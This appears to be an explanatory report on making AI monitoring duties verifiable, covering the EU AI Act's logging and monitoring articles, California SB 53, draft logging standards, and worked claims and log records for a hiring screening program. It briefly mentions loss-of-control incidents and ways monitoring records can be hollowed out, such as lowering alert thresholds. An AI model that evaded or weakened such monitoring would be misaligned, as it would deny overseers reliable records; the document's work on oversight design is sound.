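# Making AI monitoring requirements verifiable: logs, technical standards, certification and audit

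## What AI monitoring requirements ask for, and why a written policy does not show they are met

An AI monitoring requirement is a duty to observe an AI system while it is in use and to act on the findings. Legislatures have written such duties into law, notably in the European Union's AI Act, and many AI companies have adopted them as policy. Even a system that performed well in pre-release tests needs monitoring, because it may be used with different people and data after release, and its developer may change it several times a year.

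A written policy does not show that a company monitors its AI system, because the company can write "we continuously monitor our system" whether software checks the results every night or nobody has checked them since launch. A requirement becomes verifiable when someone outside the company can find out which is true without relying on the company's word.

Suppose a large employer buys a program from a software company and uses it to score 10,000 job applications a day. Recruiters interview the high scorers and reject most of the rest. If the program starts marking down applicants from one region after an update, someone should notice, and someone else should be able to determine later whether anyone did.

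### The parties and the terms

Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its own name. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. A regulator is a public authority that enforces the rules against both.

Certifiers and auditors check other people's work. A certifier issues a certification, a written statement that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. A standard is a published document of agreed requirements or methods. Accreditation is official recognition that a certifier is competent and impartial. An auditor carries out an audit, which is an examination of evidence against stated criteria, and cannot be one of the people who did the work. An audit may well result in a list of faults.

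The evidence starts with the log, an automatic, time-stamped record of events in a system. One line might show that version 3.2 of the program gave application 4,812 a score of 61 at 09:14 on 3 March. An evidence trail links logs, alerts, reviews and decisions so that an outsider can reconstruct what happened and what people did about it. An outsider with only the log could prove that the program marked down applicants from one region, but might still not know whether anyone at the employer was aware of it.

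### Monitoring duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the 2024 AI Act. Most of the Act's monitoring duties concern high-risk systems, which are systems in certain listed categories, such as recruitment.

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* deals with design. A high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime. The logging has to capture events relevant to three purposes:

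- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has modified it substantially
- supporting the provider's monitoring after sale
- supporting the deployer's monitoring in use

Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The provider of the screening program has to work out what to log from the purposes the article sets out. The article also requires the capability to log, which a program still has after somebody switches logging off. That is why other articles oblige providers and deployers to keep the logs for a minimum period.

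Article 26(5) requires the employer, as the deployer, to monitor the program's operation on the basis of the provider's instructions for use and to pass relevant information to the provider. If the employer has reason to think that the program presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator. An employer whose instructions lack detail can follow them fully and still learn very little about how the program is operating.

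Article 72 requires the provider to run a "post-market monitoring system" that collects and analyses data on performance throughout the AI system's life, including data from deployers. The provider must also write a post-market monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. Before the amendment, the European Commission was to impose a common template for that plan. The European Union has replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, on the ground that providers need room to fit the plan to their own organisation. The change probably makes it somewhat harder for an outsider to compare two providers' plans.

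Under the amendment, Articles 12 and 26(5) apply from 2 December 2027 to the categories listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The original general date was 2 August 2026, but the EU moved it because standards and national authorities were late. Accounts differ on when the EU adopted the amendment because the process had several steps. According to the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, Parliament took its position on 16 June 2026, the Council decided on 29 June, and the act is dated 8 July. It was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

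The start date of Article 72 is less clear. The postponement does not name the chapter of the Act that contains it, so on paper it has applied since August 2026. But the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is postponed. The most natural reading is that Article 72 covers no systems until that rule takes effect, and so starts to apply in practice on the same two dates.

A transitional rule may matter more to the employer than any of this. If the provider puts the program on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly, and until then the provider may keep selling copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. Even a provider that relies on the exemption will presumably need decent records to show what the design was on the cut-off date and what has changed since.

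### Frontier developers in California and New York

American states have instead started with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, according to *California SB 53* in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The law covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Most of the duties apply to "large" developers, those with revenue above a set threshold.

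SB 53 requires each large developer to write, implement and publish a frontier AI framework, a company-wide plan for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* summarizes these as risks that could lead to more than fifty deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage. SB 53 has no counterpart to the AI Act's logging article, so how closely a developer monitors its models in use depends largely on what it chose to write in its framework, which the law then requires it to follow.

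Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass; and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The list does not include a month in which the developer's monitoring did not run and nobody was harmed.

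The state receives some information even when no incident has occurred. A California Legislature analysis describes assessments, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its own models. The state's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated findings on incidents every year from 1 January 2027.

New York's counterpart is the RAISE Act. *The new frontier*, by Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, reports that the legislature amended the act within months to match California's and that the governor signed the amendment in March 2026. New York kept a shorter deadline for incident reports and lacks California's whistleblower provisions.

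Sources disagree about how much checking SB 53 provides for. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) says the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain the power to verify the companies' claims. The report, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace a year after the law passed, with Scott Singer as lead writer, is a guide to implementing the law and does not measure compliance. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law offers "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General.

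The critics have the stronger argument about the law as it stands. The duties just described mostly require companies to send the state documents that the companies wrote themselves. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, and a California State Assembly committee analysis lists their removal among the changes the bill's backers made to meet opposition. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) adds that state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. Ziosi and colleagues do not really dispute the gap, since they want California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The state has since announced further work on mandatory standards and oversight, in *Governor Newsom's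 nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

### From a promise to a record that an outsider can check

Suppose the employer's policy contains this sentence: "Every week we compare rejection rates across groups of applicants, and we review every alert within two working days." The employer could offer four things to support it.

With **a promise**, the employer publishes only the sentence. This has some value, because a public statement that proves false can embarrass the employer and perhaps lead to a lawsuit. But the sentence would read the same if the weekly comparison stopped, so it can't show that the comparison is still being done.

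In a **procedure document**, the employer writes that the analytics team runs the comparison each Monday, that a gap above five percentage points raises an alert, and that the head of recruitment reviews the alert. A reader can now judge the plan, and might object that five points is too wide. But the document doesn't show whether anybody follows the plan, since a team can write a good procedure and then ignore it.

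**A record that the procedure ran** is evidence of what the employer did. The employer's entry for Monday 2 March shows that the 06:00 comparison found a gap of 6.1 points and an alert was raised, that a review opened on Tuesday at 10:15, and that the update was withdrawn. A Monday with no entry is easy to notice. But the employer makes and stores the record and chooses which parts to hand over, so somebody could have filled in the missing weeks the night before an inspection.

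**A record that an outsider can check** is one the auditor can compare with separate evidence. Suppose the log shows comparisons covering 8,000 applications a day, while a separate count from the employer's recruitment inbox shows 10,000 arriving. The auditor knows that a fifth of the applications went unmonitored, even though every entry in the log is true. If an outside party also receives a digital fingerprint of the log each night (a short code computed from its contents), the auditor can tell whether anyone rewrote the entries later.

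The legal duties fall at different points on this scale. A frontier framework under SB 53 is a promise or a procedure document, depending on how much detail the developer includes. The monitoring plan under Article 72 is a procedure document. The logs required by Article 12 can be used to build a record that the procedure ran, but the article's text does not require that anyone be able to detect a deleted entry or a missing batch of applications.

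### Whether companies keep voluntary commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 of the leading companies that signed the commitments from July 2023 onwards. Theirs is the fullest test of published AI commitments so far. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' own wording, giving 480 pairs of company and indicator. For each pair, they searched documents the company had published up to 31 December 2024, by hand and with an AI search tool. A company scored 1 if they found enough public documentation to show that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers scored every pair independently and agreed on 363 (75.6%); the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

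The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed a year after the first group. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, but only the lower one fits the other figures. The commitment has three indicators, so the 16 companies could score 48 points in total. If 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks, the other five scored at most two points each, for a total of 10 points, or 20.8%.

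A company could score zero on a commitment it had kept, because only one of the eight, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company may have excellent security and not disclose it, sometimes for good reason. The scores measure public evidence of conduct, not the conduct itself. This limits what the study can show about the companies, but it is also the study's most useful result for anyone designing a requirement. Well over a year after most of the companies had signed, a careful team with hundreds of documents could not tell broken promises from undocumented ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the design of the commitments, which included no mechanism for monitoring whether companies carried them out.

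High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of them don't make models that generate either, so they met the commitment automatically. Membership of an information-sharing forum was also easier to document than the sharing it was supposed to bring about. All 16 companies scored for belonging to such a forum, because all had joined a government consortium, but only seven scored for belonging to one that demonstrably shares information about risks.

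Other assessments reach similar conclusions on weaker evidence. Expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) saw a "persistent gap" between companies' published frameworks and their actual safety practices, though this is a panel's judgement and the institute campaigns on AI risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, makes a more specific allegation in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex's cybersecurity capability as "High" when it released the model in February 2026, and the group believes this should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's own framework. Outsiders can read the framework and argue about what it means, but they need OpenAI's records to find out which safeguards were running on the day of release.

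### Whether transparency and liability are enough

There is a respectable case for requiring only disclosure. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because detailed rules cannot keep up with the pace at which AI develops. A stronger position, which goes beyond Bailey's, holds that disclosure is enough because once a company has published its commitments, the law can punish false statements, employees can report breaches, and courts can make the company pay for harm. On this view, the company has every reason to monitor well by whatever method works best, and the state does not need to fix current logging methods in a rule or pay inspectors to read the logs. Disclosure to outsiders also carries risks, since publishing every detail of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief.

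But each of these mechanisms starts only after somebody learns that something went wrong. If an update to the screening program wrongly lowered the scores of 1% of applicants, it would affect 100 people a day, or 3,000 in a month of daily use. Each would receive an ordinary rejection and have no reason to sue. An applicant who suspected something would need the logs to prove it, so liability depends on records at least as much as an audit does. Liability is weaker still for frontier models because SB 53, as Latham & Watkins point out, does not make developers liable for harm further downstream.

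Whistleblowers can see inside the company. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, California bans retaliation against them and requires anonymous reporting channels. Whistleblowers are valuable when someone has made a decision that alarms a colleague, but a comparison that stopped running in April may go unreported because nobody has noticed.

So the strength of each side's case depends on how visible the failure is. When a shop's chatbot insults customers, they have the evidence on their screens, and publicity and lawsuits may well be enough. The argument for verification is much stronger when harm is spread thinly over people who cannot see its cause, or when it would be so large that compensation afterwards is little use. Verification also does not require publishing everything, because a regulator or an auditor can examine sensitive records in confidence. That is part of the appeal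 of the mandatory audits that California and dozens of countries now want, according to *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026).

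## Rewriting a monitoring duty as claims that can be checked

Article 26(5) requires the employer to monitor the screening program, but an auditor can't check that duty as worded because almost any activity would count as monitoring. The employer first has to rewrite the duty as testable claims, which are statements specific enough that a record could prove them false.

Few organisations seem to have turned their monitoring duties into checkable claims. Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026), in *From Obligation to Specification*, surveyed 15 professionals, most of them working on projects that the AI Act affects. Six relied on checklists, tables or wikis filled in by hand, none collected evidence automatically, and only one reported internal requirements that were fully in place and monitored. The sample is tiny, and because it leans towards organisations already interested in the Act, practice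 elsewhere is probably worse. Compliance-checking software offers limited help. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) found that these tools are better at identifying a system's legal category than at assessing the duties that follow, and only four covered record-keeping.

### The screening program in more detail

The program scores each day's 10,000 applications from 0 to 100 and shortlists the top fifth. The human reviewers are recruiters, who choose whom to interview from the shortlist and can rescue any of the other 8,000 applicants. Everyone else gets a rejection. The provider's instructions for use list the types of job on which it has tested the program. The employer's analytics team runs the monitoring, and its head of recruitment handles alerts.

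### From the duty to a claim

The employer should start by splitting the duty into separate acts. Article 26(5) contains three: monitor, inform and suspend. Article 26(2) adds that the people overseeing the system must have the necessary competence, training and authority (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 26*). *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) similarly sorts the Act's high-risk requirements into 11 groups, divides each group into smaller requirements, and attaches to each one an activity that an assessor can carry out.

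For each act, the employer then writes a claim with seven parts: the event to be detected, the population covered, the threshold, the time limit, the person responsible, the record that would prove the claim, and the finding that would refute it.

The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* guide starts with the system's purpose and conditions of use, identifies situations that could lead to harm, and then covers what to record. Here the obvious danger is that the program starts marking down one group of applicants, so the event to record is a low selection rate for that group. The selection rate is the share of the group's applicants that the program shortlists.

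An employer that is vague about which applications its claim covers can leave out the jobs with the worst figures. It should write "every application received in the previous seven days, for every job". New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a yearly independent bias audit of certain hiring software, has a similar problem because companies largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*.

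The employer would do better to set its alert threshold as a ratio of selection rates, with an alert below 0.80. Its existing policy raises an alert when rejection rates differ by more than five percentage points. If the program shortlists 20% of one group and 15% of another, the gap is exactly five points, so there is no alert, yet applicants in the second group are a quarter less likely to be shortlisted. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains that New York's "impact ratio" is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, which here gives 15/20, or 0.75. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) describes established comparisons of selection rates, including the US federal four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign.

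Ratios are unreliable for small groups, though. If the program shortlists 20% of everyone and treats a group of 50 exactly like the rest, chance alone will push the group's ratio below 0.80 about one week in five. For a group of 500, that falls to about one week in a hundred. So the employer sets a minimum of 500 and combines several weeks of data for smaller groups. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends setting explicit tolerances for false alarms and missed problems, and recalibrating thresholds on a schedule and after major changes.

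The time limit should be stated together with the person who must meet it, because a deadline given to "the team" leaves no one in particular responsible. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives a clinical example in which senior clinicians and safety teams interpret the warning signals weekly or monthly, and again after any incident or software update. The employer should name a role and a deputy to cover absences.

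The refuting finding is a good test of the other six parts. If nobody can say what an auditor would have to find to show that the claim is false, something is missing from them. Engineers who write formal safety arguments call such a finding a "defeater", and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) grades each one on whether it states what fails, where and why. "Monitoring may be unreliable" would score badly on all three, while "The comparison on 9 March left out warehouse jobs, because those applications arrive through a separate form" would score well.

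The employer's first draft might contain these four claims:

| Claim | Threshold and time limit | Person responsible | Record that would prove it | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weekly comparison:** software compares selection rates across all applications from the previous seven days | Alert if any group's impact ratio is below 0.80; every Monday by 06:00 | Head of analytics | Dated entry with the program version, number of applications and each ratio | A Monday with no entry; fewer applications in the entry than arrived; a low ratio with no alert |
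| **Alert review:** the head of recruitment reviews every alert and gives a decision with reasons | All alerts; within two working days | Head of recruitment or named deputy | Times of the alert, review and decision, with the reviewer's name | An alert with a late or missing decision |
| **Version test:** the analytics team scores the same 5,000 past applications with the old and new versions | No release if any group's ratio falls by more than 0.05; before first live use | Head of analytics | Both sets of scores and the release decision | A live score from a version with no earlier test |
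| **Suspension:** the employer stops using the program and informs the provider and regulator if a review finds that it may present a risk | Stop within four hours; send notices within 24 hours | Head of recruitment | Times of the decision, the stop and each acknowledgement | A score dated after the deadline; a notice that nobody acknowledged |

The Act says "without undue delay", so the hours in the last row are the employer's own reading, which a regulator may reject.

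### Checking the claims against the AI Act

A draft like this can be precise and still leave things out. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) provides a checklist that can be used to find omissions. The team worked with the bank Intesa Sanpaolo to break Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV of the Act into 94 checklist items and 488 guiding questions for recruitment software built on another company's language model. The record-keeping questions cover the numerical thresholds for a risk, who receives an alert, whether the log shows that a planned check took place and what it found, and how much time passed between the first warning and a suspension. The four claims address most of these questions.

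They do less well on a question about what should happen as soon as an alert goes out. The toolkit's example is an automatic freeze on new decisions. If a fault begins just after Monday's comparison, the program scores 70,000 applications before the next comparison and up to 20,000 more while the alert waits for review. The employer can reduce the 70,000 by running the comparison daily, and can limit the harm from the further 20,000 by holding all rejections while a review is open.

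Several of the questions concern changes in a third-party model that the provider doesn't control, and the version test can miss these too. If the screening program calls a language model over the internet, that model's developer could change it while the program remains "version 3.2", and nothing would trigger the test. Scoring the same 5,000 applications every week, whatever the version number, would test for these changes too.

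The toolkit also includes questions about use outside the intended purpose, such as running a program designed for engineers on applications for executive posts. None of the four claims covers this, so the employer needs a fifth claim, that the program scores applications only for job types listed in the provider's instructions and that the head of recruitment stops any other use within one working day. The log has to show the job type beside every score. One score for an unlisted job type still in use after the deadline would refute the claim.

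The toolkit has limits as a check on an employer. Punzi and colleagues wrote it for providers, so it covers the employer's duty mainly through the requirement that logs support the employer's monitoring. They have not yet evaluated it in user studies. Its questions also have no pass marks, so a company could answer the one about thresholds with an impact ratio as low as 0.30.

A list of common failures helps in turning a monitoring duty into claims that can be checked. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao et al., 2026) describes companies that measure performance but set no absolute threshold ("better than baseline" doesn't count), test carefully before release but not afterwards, or give staff an override they can't use in time. Its experts identified 37 such gaps in 41 questionnaire answers about nine AI systems, most densely in human oversight.

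### Parts that remain matters of judgement

The weekly comparison, the version test and the limit on job types leave little room for dispute once the employer has set the numbers, but the alert review and the suspension depend on judgement. The employer must suspend use when it has "reason to consider" that the program may present a risk, and no ratio can settle whether it has such a reason. A low ratio might come from a faulty update, or from a recruitment fair that attracted many unqualified applicants from one region. The head of recruitment has to decide which, and the record can show that the right person decided on time but not that the decision was correct.

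Competence is also hard to check. The employer could claim that every reviewer has passed a training test, but a reviewer can pass and still approve whatever the program recommends. Authority is easier to check, because an auditor can look up whether the head of recruitment's account can switch the program off.

The employer should label these decisions as judgements rather than invent a score for them, and should record who decided, what they knew at the time and why they rejected the alternative. A second qualified person can then judge a sample of old alerts without seeing the original decisions. Frequent disagreement would suggest that the result depends heavily on who is on duty, though it wouldn't prove that either person was wrong.

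### Process claims and outcome claims

All five of the employer's claims are process claims, meaning claims that people or software carried out a step. An outcome claim is about the result, for example that the employer catches harmful errors. Buscemi and colleagues draw a similar line between "controls", such as procedures and documentation, and "testing", which measures how a system behaves. Every check they list for human oversight and record-keeping is a control, so an employer could pass them all without showing that a reviewer had ever caught a mistake.

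Process claims are attractive because they are easy to verify. An auditor can check the alert review by subtracting one timestamp from another. But the head of recruitment can satisfy the claim without investigating the alerts, by opening each one, typing "no action needed" and closing it 20 seconds later.

An outcome claim is harder to satisfy without doing the work, but harder to verify, because somebody has to establish which rejections were wrong. The employer might have recruiters re-read 200 randomly chosen rejected applications a week without seeing the scores, and claim that the recruiters would have interviewed no more than 5% of those applicants. This takes staff time, and recruiters have biases and disagree with one another. A bad month may also reflect a change in who applied.

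*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) measured how human review affected an AI recruiting tool's recommendations. They scored at most 0.699 on a measure of gender fairness before recruiters reviewed them, and 0.791 afterwards. A process claim that recruiters looked at every recommendation could be true whether or not the score improved.

A system can still meet an outcome claim while performing badly. *Policy Cards* (2025), a proposal for machine-readable rules for AI agents, includes a medical triage example with two targets. The process target is a median wait of 15 minutes for a clinician's review to be completed. The outcome target is that clinicians later judge 90% of the system's escalations to be warranted. A system that escalated one obvious emergency a month and missed all the others would score 100% on the outcome target, so the example also needs a target that counts missed cases.

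It makes sense to write process claims for routine steps, where a failure shows up within days, and at least one outcome claim for each serious harm. If the reviews all happen on time but recruiters still find many good applicants among those rejected, the employer knows its procedure needs changing.

### Whether precise claims invite box-ticking

The main objection to this approach is that staff learn to produce the records the auditor checks and stop asking whether the program treats applicants fairly.

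New York's hiring law gives the objection some support. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected 116 bias audits and note that advocates, researchers and even some auditors argue that these audits are not holistic evaluations of the tools. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) showed in *Local Law 144* that the prescribed measure can also miss bias. For software that produces scores, the city's rule compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose two groups have 5,000 applicants each, and half of each group scores above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But if 1,800 of the 2,000 shortlisted applicants come from the first group and 200 from the second, the second group's selection rate is a ninth of the first's.

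A vague claim is worse, because nothing could show it to be false. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise that its safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". That promise stays true even if the developer never updates them, and the evaluators could only ask for more detail on what would make an update necessary. Filippi and colleagues could show exactly where New York's measure goes wrong because the city had written it down. The city had already replaced an earlier version that compared average scores.

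Some of New York's trouble also comes from gaps in its rules. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules let companies decide whether the law covers them and let auditors decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. More precise rules would help with this, but not with the weak enforcement that the New York State Comptroller criticised in an audit described in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

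The objection is partly right, because the claims could come to replace the duty. Suppose the employer meets all five claims, and then a recruiter notices that the program has been rejecting everyone with a foreign degree. Article 26(5) still requires the employer to act, even if its ratios look good.

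## Deciding which events to record

The employer can work out most of what it must log from its five claims. For each claim, it lists the events an auditor would need to see to show that the claim is false. For example, an auditor can discover that the weekly comparison covered too few applications only if the log records every application received, as well as every score. The other main entries, such as job types and review times, appear in the claims themselves.

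This method misses events that nobody thought to make a claim about, such as an attack on the program. Two draft standards on AI logging can help fill such gaps, though neither was final in June 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*).

### The draft international standard, ISO/IEC 24970

ISO and IEC, which publish international technical standards, are preparing ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging. Their European counterparts circulated a draft for comment as CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025). It sorts the triggers for logging, meaning the occurrences that make a system write an entry, into three groups:

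- **Normal operation** includes users' requests and their outcomes, software errors, unusual inputs and possible attacks. The screening program would log every score and every application it failed to read.
- **Automated monitoring** includes signs of unwanted bias, inputs of a kind the system was not built for, and model drift, a gradual change in how well a model performs. The employer's Monday comparison belongs here.
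- **Human oversight** includes manual interventions and audits, such as a recruiter rescuing a rejected applicant or the head of recruitment closing an alert.

The clause on design makes risk the main basis for choosing what to log. The provider must also explain and justify its choice of events in the technical documentation. If the screening program doesn't log unreadable applications, an auditor can check the documentation to see whether the provider had a reason or forgot. Timestamps should be as accurate as the type of event requires, and entries should follow the order of events where feasible. The provider must specify how the system handles failures such as a full log. If a screening program kept scoring applications after its log filled up, it would reject people without leaving any record.

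For log contents, VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists error codes, their severity, the system's response to each error (retries, fallbacks, escalation), timestamps, and the identities of components and users where privacy permits. This list suits software whose failures produce visible errors. An update that marks down applicants from one region may produce no error, so the employer should use the list to supplement its own.

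Under the clause on storage and access, the organisation keeps logs long-term only when legal or regulatory duties require it, and backs them up securely. The organisation sets rules on who may read, write or delete them. An outside party such as an auditor needs permission to access the logs, and must guarantee that it will store them securely and delete them when it no longer needs them.

### What an open data format costs an auditor

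The draft lets the provider choose the log format. Its annex contains an example data structure, but using it is optional. An early proposal for the standard, *AI system logging*, which Britain's standards body BSI published for comment, would have defined log formats with machine-readable schemas, which describe each field so that software can check it automatically. AI auditors had told the proposal's author that they had trouble with inconsistent definitions of metrics and with the way companies passed technical data to them.

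Flexibility is reasonable because an insulin pump and a screening program have few fields in common, but it makes audits harder. Suppose an auditor examines three screening programs. One records "rejected", another records "0", and the third records only the score, so the auditor has to find out what the cut-off was that day. The auditor must write and test a separate conversion for each program, and a mistake in a conversion can look like a fault in the program. The provider must document the structure it uses, which helps. An employer can also use the purchase contract to require a plain description of every field and an export in one fixed format.

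### The draft European standard, prEN 18229-1

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) builds on the international draft and covers the logging duties in the AI Act, mainly for providers. Its most useful addition is a definition of traceability. Article 12 requires logs to ensure "a level of traceability", but *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that the Act never defines the word. *prEN 18229-1* defines it as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs for a regulator or the provider to verify that the system was running as the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This makes the version and the job type essential fields for the screening program. The definition does not cover why an applicant scored 61 or whether anyone responded to an alert.

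The draft also requires the provider to decide how much traceability the system needs based on the harm it could do. If the harm is irreversible, for example, the logs have to last long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its cause. Wrongly rejecting a job applicant probably counts as irreversible, because the applicant can seldom get the job after the employer has hired somebody else.

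The draft then groups the events to log by purpose: analysing hazardous situations, spotting possible substantial modifications, and supporting monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer in use. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not happen, so the log should contain an entry for a Monday comparison that never ran.

### Worked cases from the Spanish supervisory agency

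Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), gives worked examples in a record-keeping guide that is not legally binding. The guide's method has five steps: identify why the organisation needs a record, set the record's objectives, define its scope, design its fields, and name the people responsible.

For example, the record for an AI system that delivers insulin to diabetic patients should help detect anything that could endanger a patient's life. It contains the time, type and amount of each dose, the blood glucose level before and after, alerts about dangerous patterns, other medicines, and changes to the diet or prescribed dose. If a patient's glucose falls from high to dangerously low after a dose, the two readings show that the dose was too large for the patient at that moment. The entries on diet and medicines help an investigator tell whether the system miscalculated or lacked information.

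A system that evaluates employees for promotion is similar to the screening program. Its record includes each candidate's profile and scores, the users who took each action, the resulting decisions and their justification, and alerts about patterns such as frequent promotion of one gender.

Neither example includes the software version, although AESIA's general list of fields does. An employer that copied the promotion example therefore couldn't tell from its logs whether a run of low scores began with an update. The insulin example includes alerts but not who received them or what that person did. AESIA offers both examples as illustrations, and they are more useful as a starting point than as templates.

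For its remaining example, a system that recognises employees' faces to record attendance, the guide applies the legal minimum that Article 12(3) sets for remote biometric identification: the times of each use, the reference database, any input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result, normally at least two. AESIA's example adds the system's confidence in the match, the camera, the location and any software or hardware changes. These additions are worthwhile, but the larger gap in the legal minimum is that it covers only inputs that led to a match. An auditor can therefore investigate a false match but may find no record of a face that the system should have recognised and didn't.

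### A sample record for the screening program

The employer needs one kind of record for each application and another for each weekly comparison. The same eight fields can serve for both:

| Field | Score for one application | Weekly comparison |
|---|---|---|
| **Time** | Wednesday 11 March 2026, 14:22:07 | Monday 16 March 2026, 05:40:00 |
| **Model and configuration version** | Program 3.3; settings 118 | Program 3.3; settings 118; comparison software 1.4 |
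| **Input reference** | Application 6,130; job type "warehouse supervisor" | All 70,000 applications received from 9 to 15 March |
| **Output** | Score 61; not shortlisted | Lowest impact ratio 0.75 (15.3% of one group shortlisted, against 20.4% of the most-selected group) |
| **Monitor result** | Job type is on the provider's list: pass | Ratio is below 0.80: fail |
| **Alert number** | None | A-31 |
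| **Reviewer** | None | Head of recruitment; opened 17 March, 10:15; decided 16:30 |
| **Action taken** | Rejection sent 13 March, 09:00 | Program stopped 17 March, 17:05; provider and regulator acknowledged notices 18 March, 09:20 |

Each column combines several log entries, because the reviewer and the action are not yet known when the comparison runs. The software writes a new entry at each step and includes the same application or alert number in each one, so the auditor can join the entries and no one has to edit an old one.

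The log should record the configuration version as well as the program version, because a change of settings can alter the results by itself. If the shortlist were narrowed from the top fifth to the top tenth, thousands more applicants would miss it even though the model was the same. The input reference points to the stored application instead of copying it, which keeps personal data out of the log but works only while the employer still has the original. Driouich and colleagues also require an identifier for the AI system, which the employer will need once it runs a second one.

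### Logging the monitoring itself

Scores alone prove that the program ran and not that anyone watched it, so the log must include the alerts, reviews and closures.

*Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that the AI Act also treats logging and human oversight as separate duties. A complete log of scores therefore does not satisfy the duty of oversight. The paper cites a standard from OWASP, a software security organisation, that requires audit logs for security-critical actions to include who approved the action, when, with what parameters, and what they decided.

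The employer should also log the comparisons that find nothing wrong. If it logs only alerts, a month of fair scores and a month in which the monitoring was broken produce the same empty log. A comparison that fails to start can't write a log entry, so a separate program should write one at 06:00 on Monday if no result has arrived.

The log should also record changes to the monitoring itself. Lowering the alert threshold from 0.80 to 0.60 can stop most alerts without changing any results, so the entry should include who made the change, the old and new values, and the reason. The entry that closes an alert should include the decision and which applications the reviewer opened. If the reviewer opened none, the auditor has good reason to ask how they reached the decision.

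### What changes for AI agents

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in several steps and chooses many of them itself. Suppose the employer replaces its scoring program with an agent that reads an application, searches a register of professional licences, queries another company's agent to confirm past jobs, and writes a recommendation. Each request to outside software is a tool call. A log containing only the application and the recommendation would leave out most of what happened.

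*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that the record of each tool call include the instruction behind it, the permission the agent used, what the agent sent and received, and whether a policy check allowed the call. The log should show the agent's permissions at the time of the call. If the agent opened an applicant's medical file in March, an auditor can't tell from its June permissions whether it had access in March.

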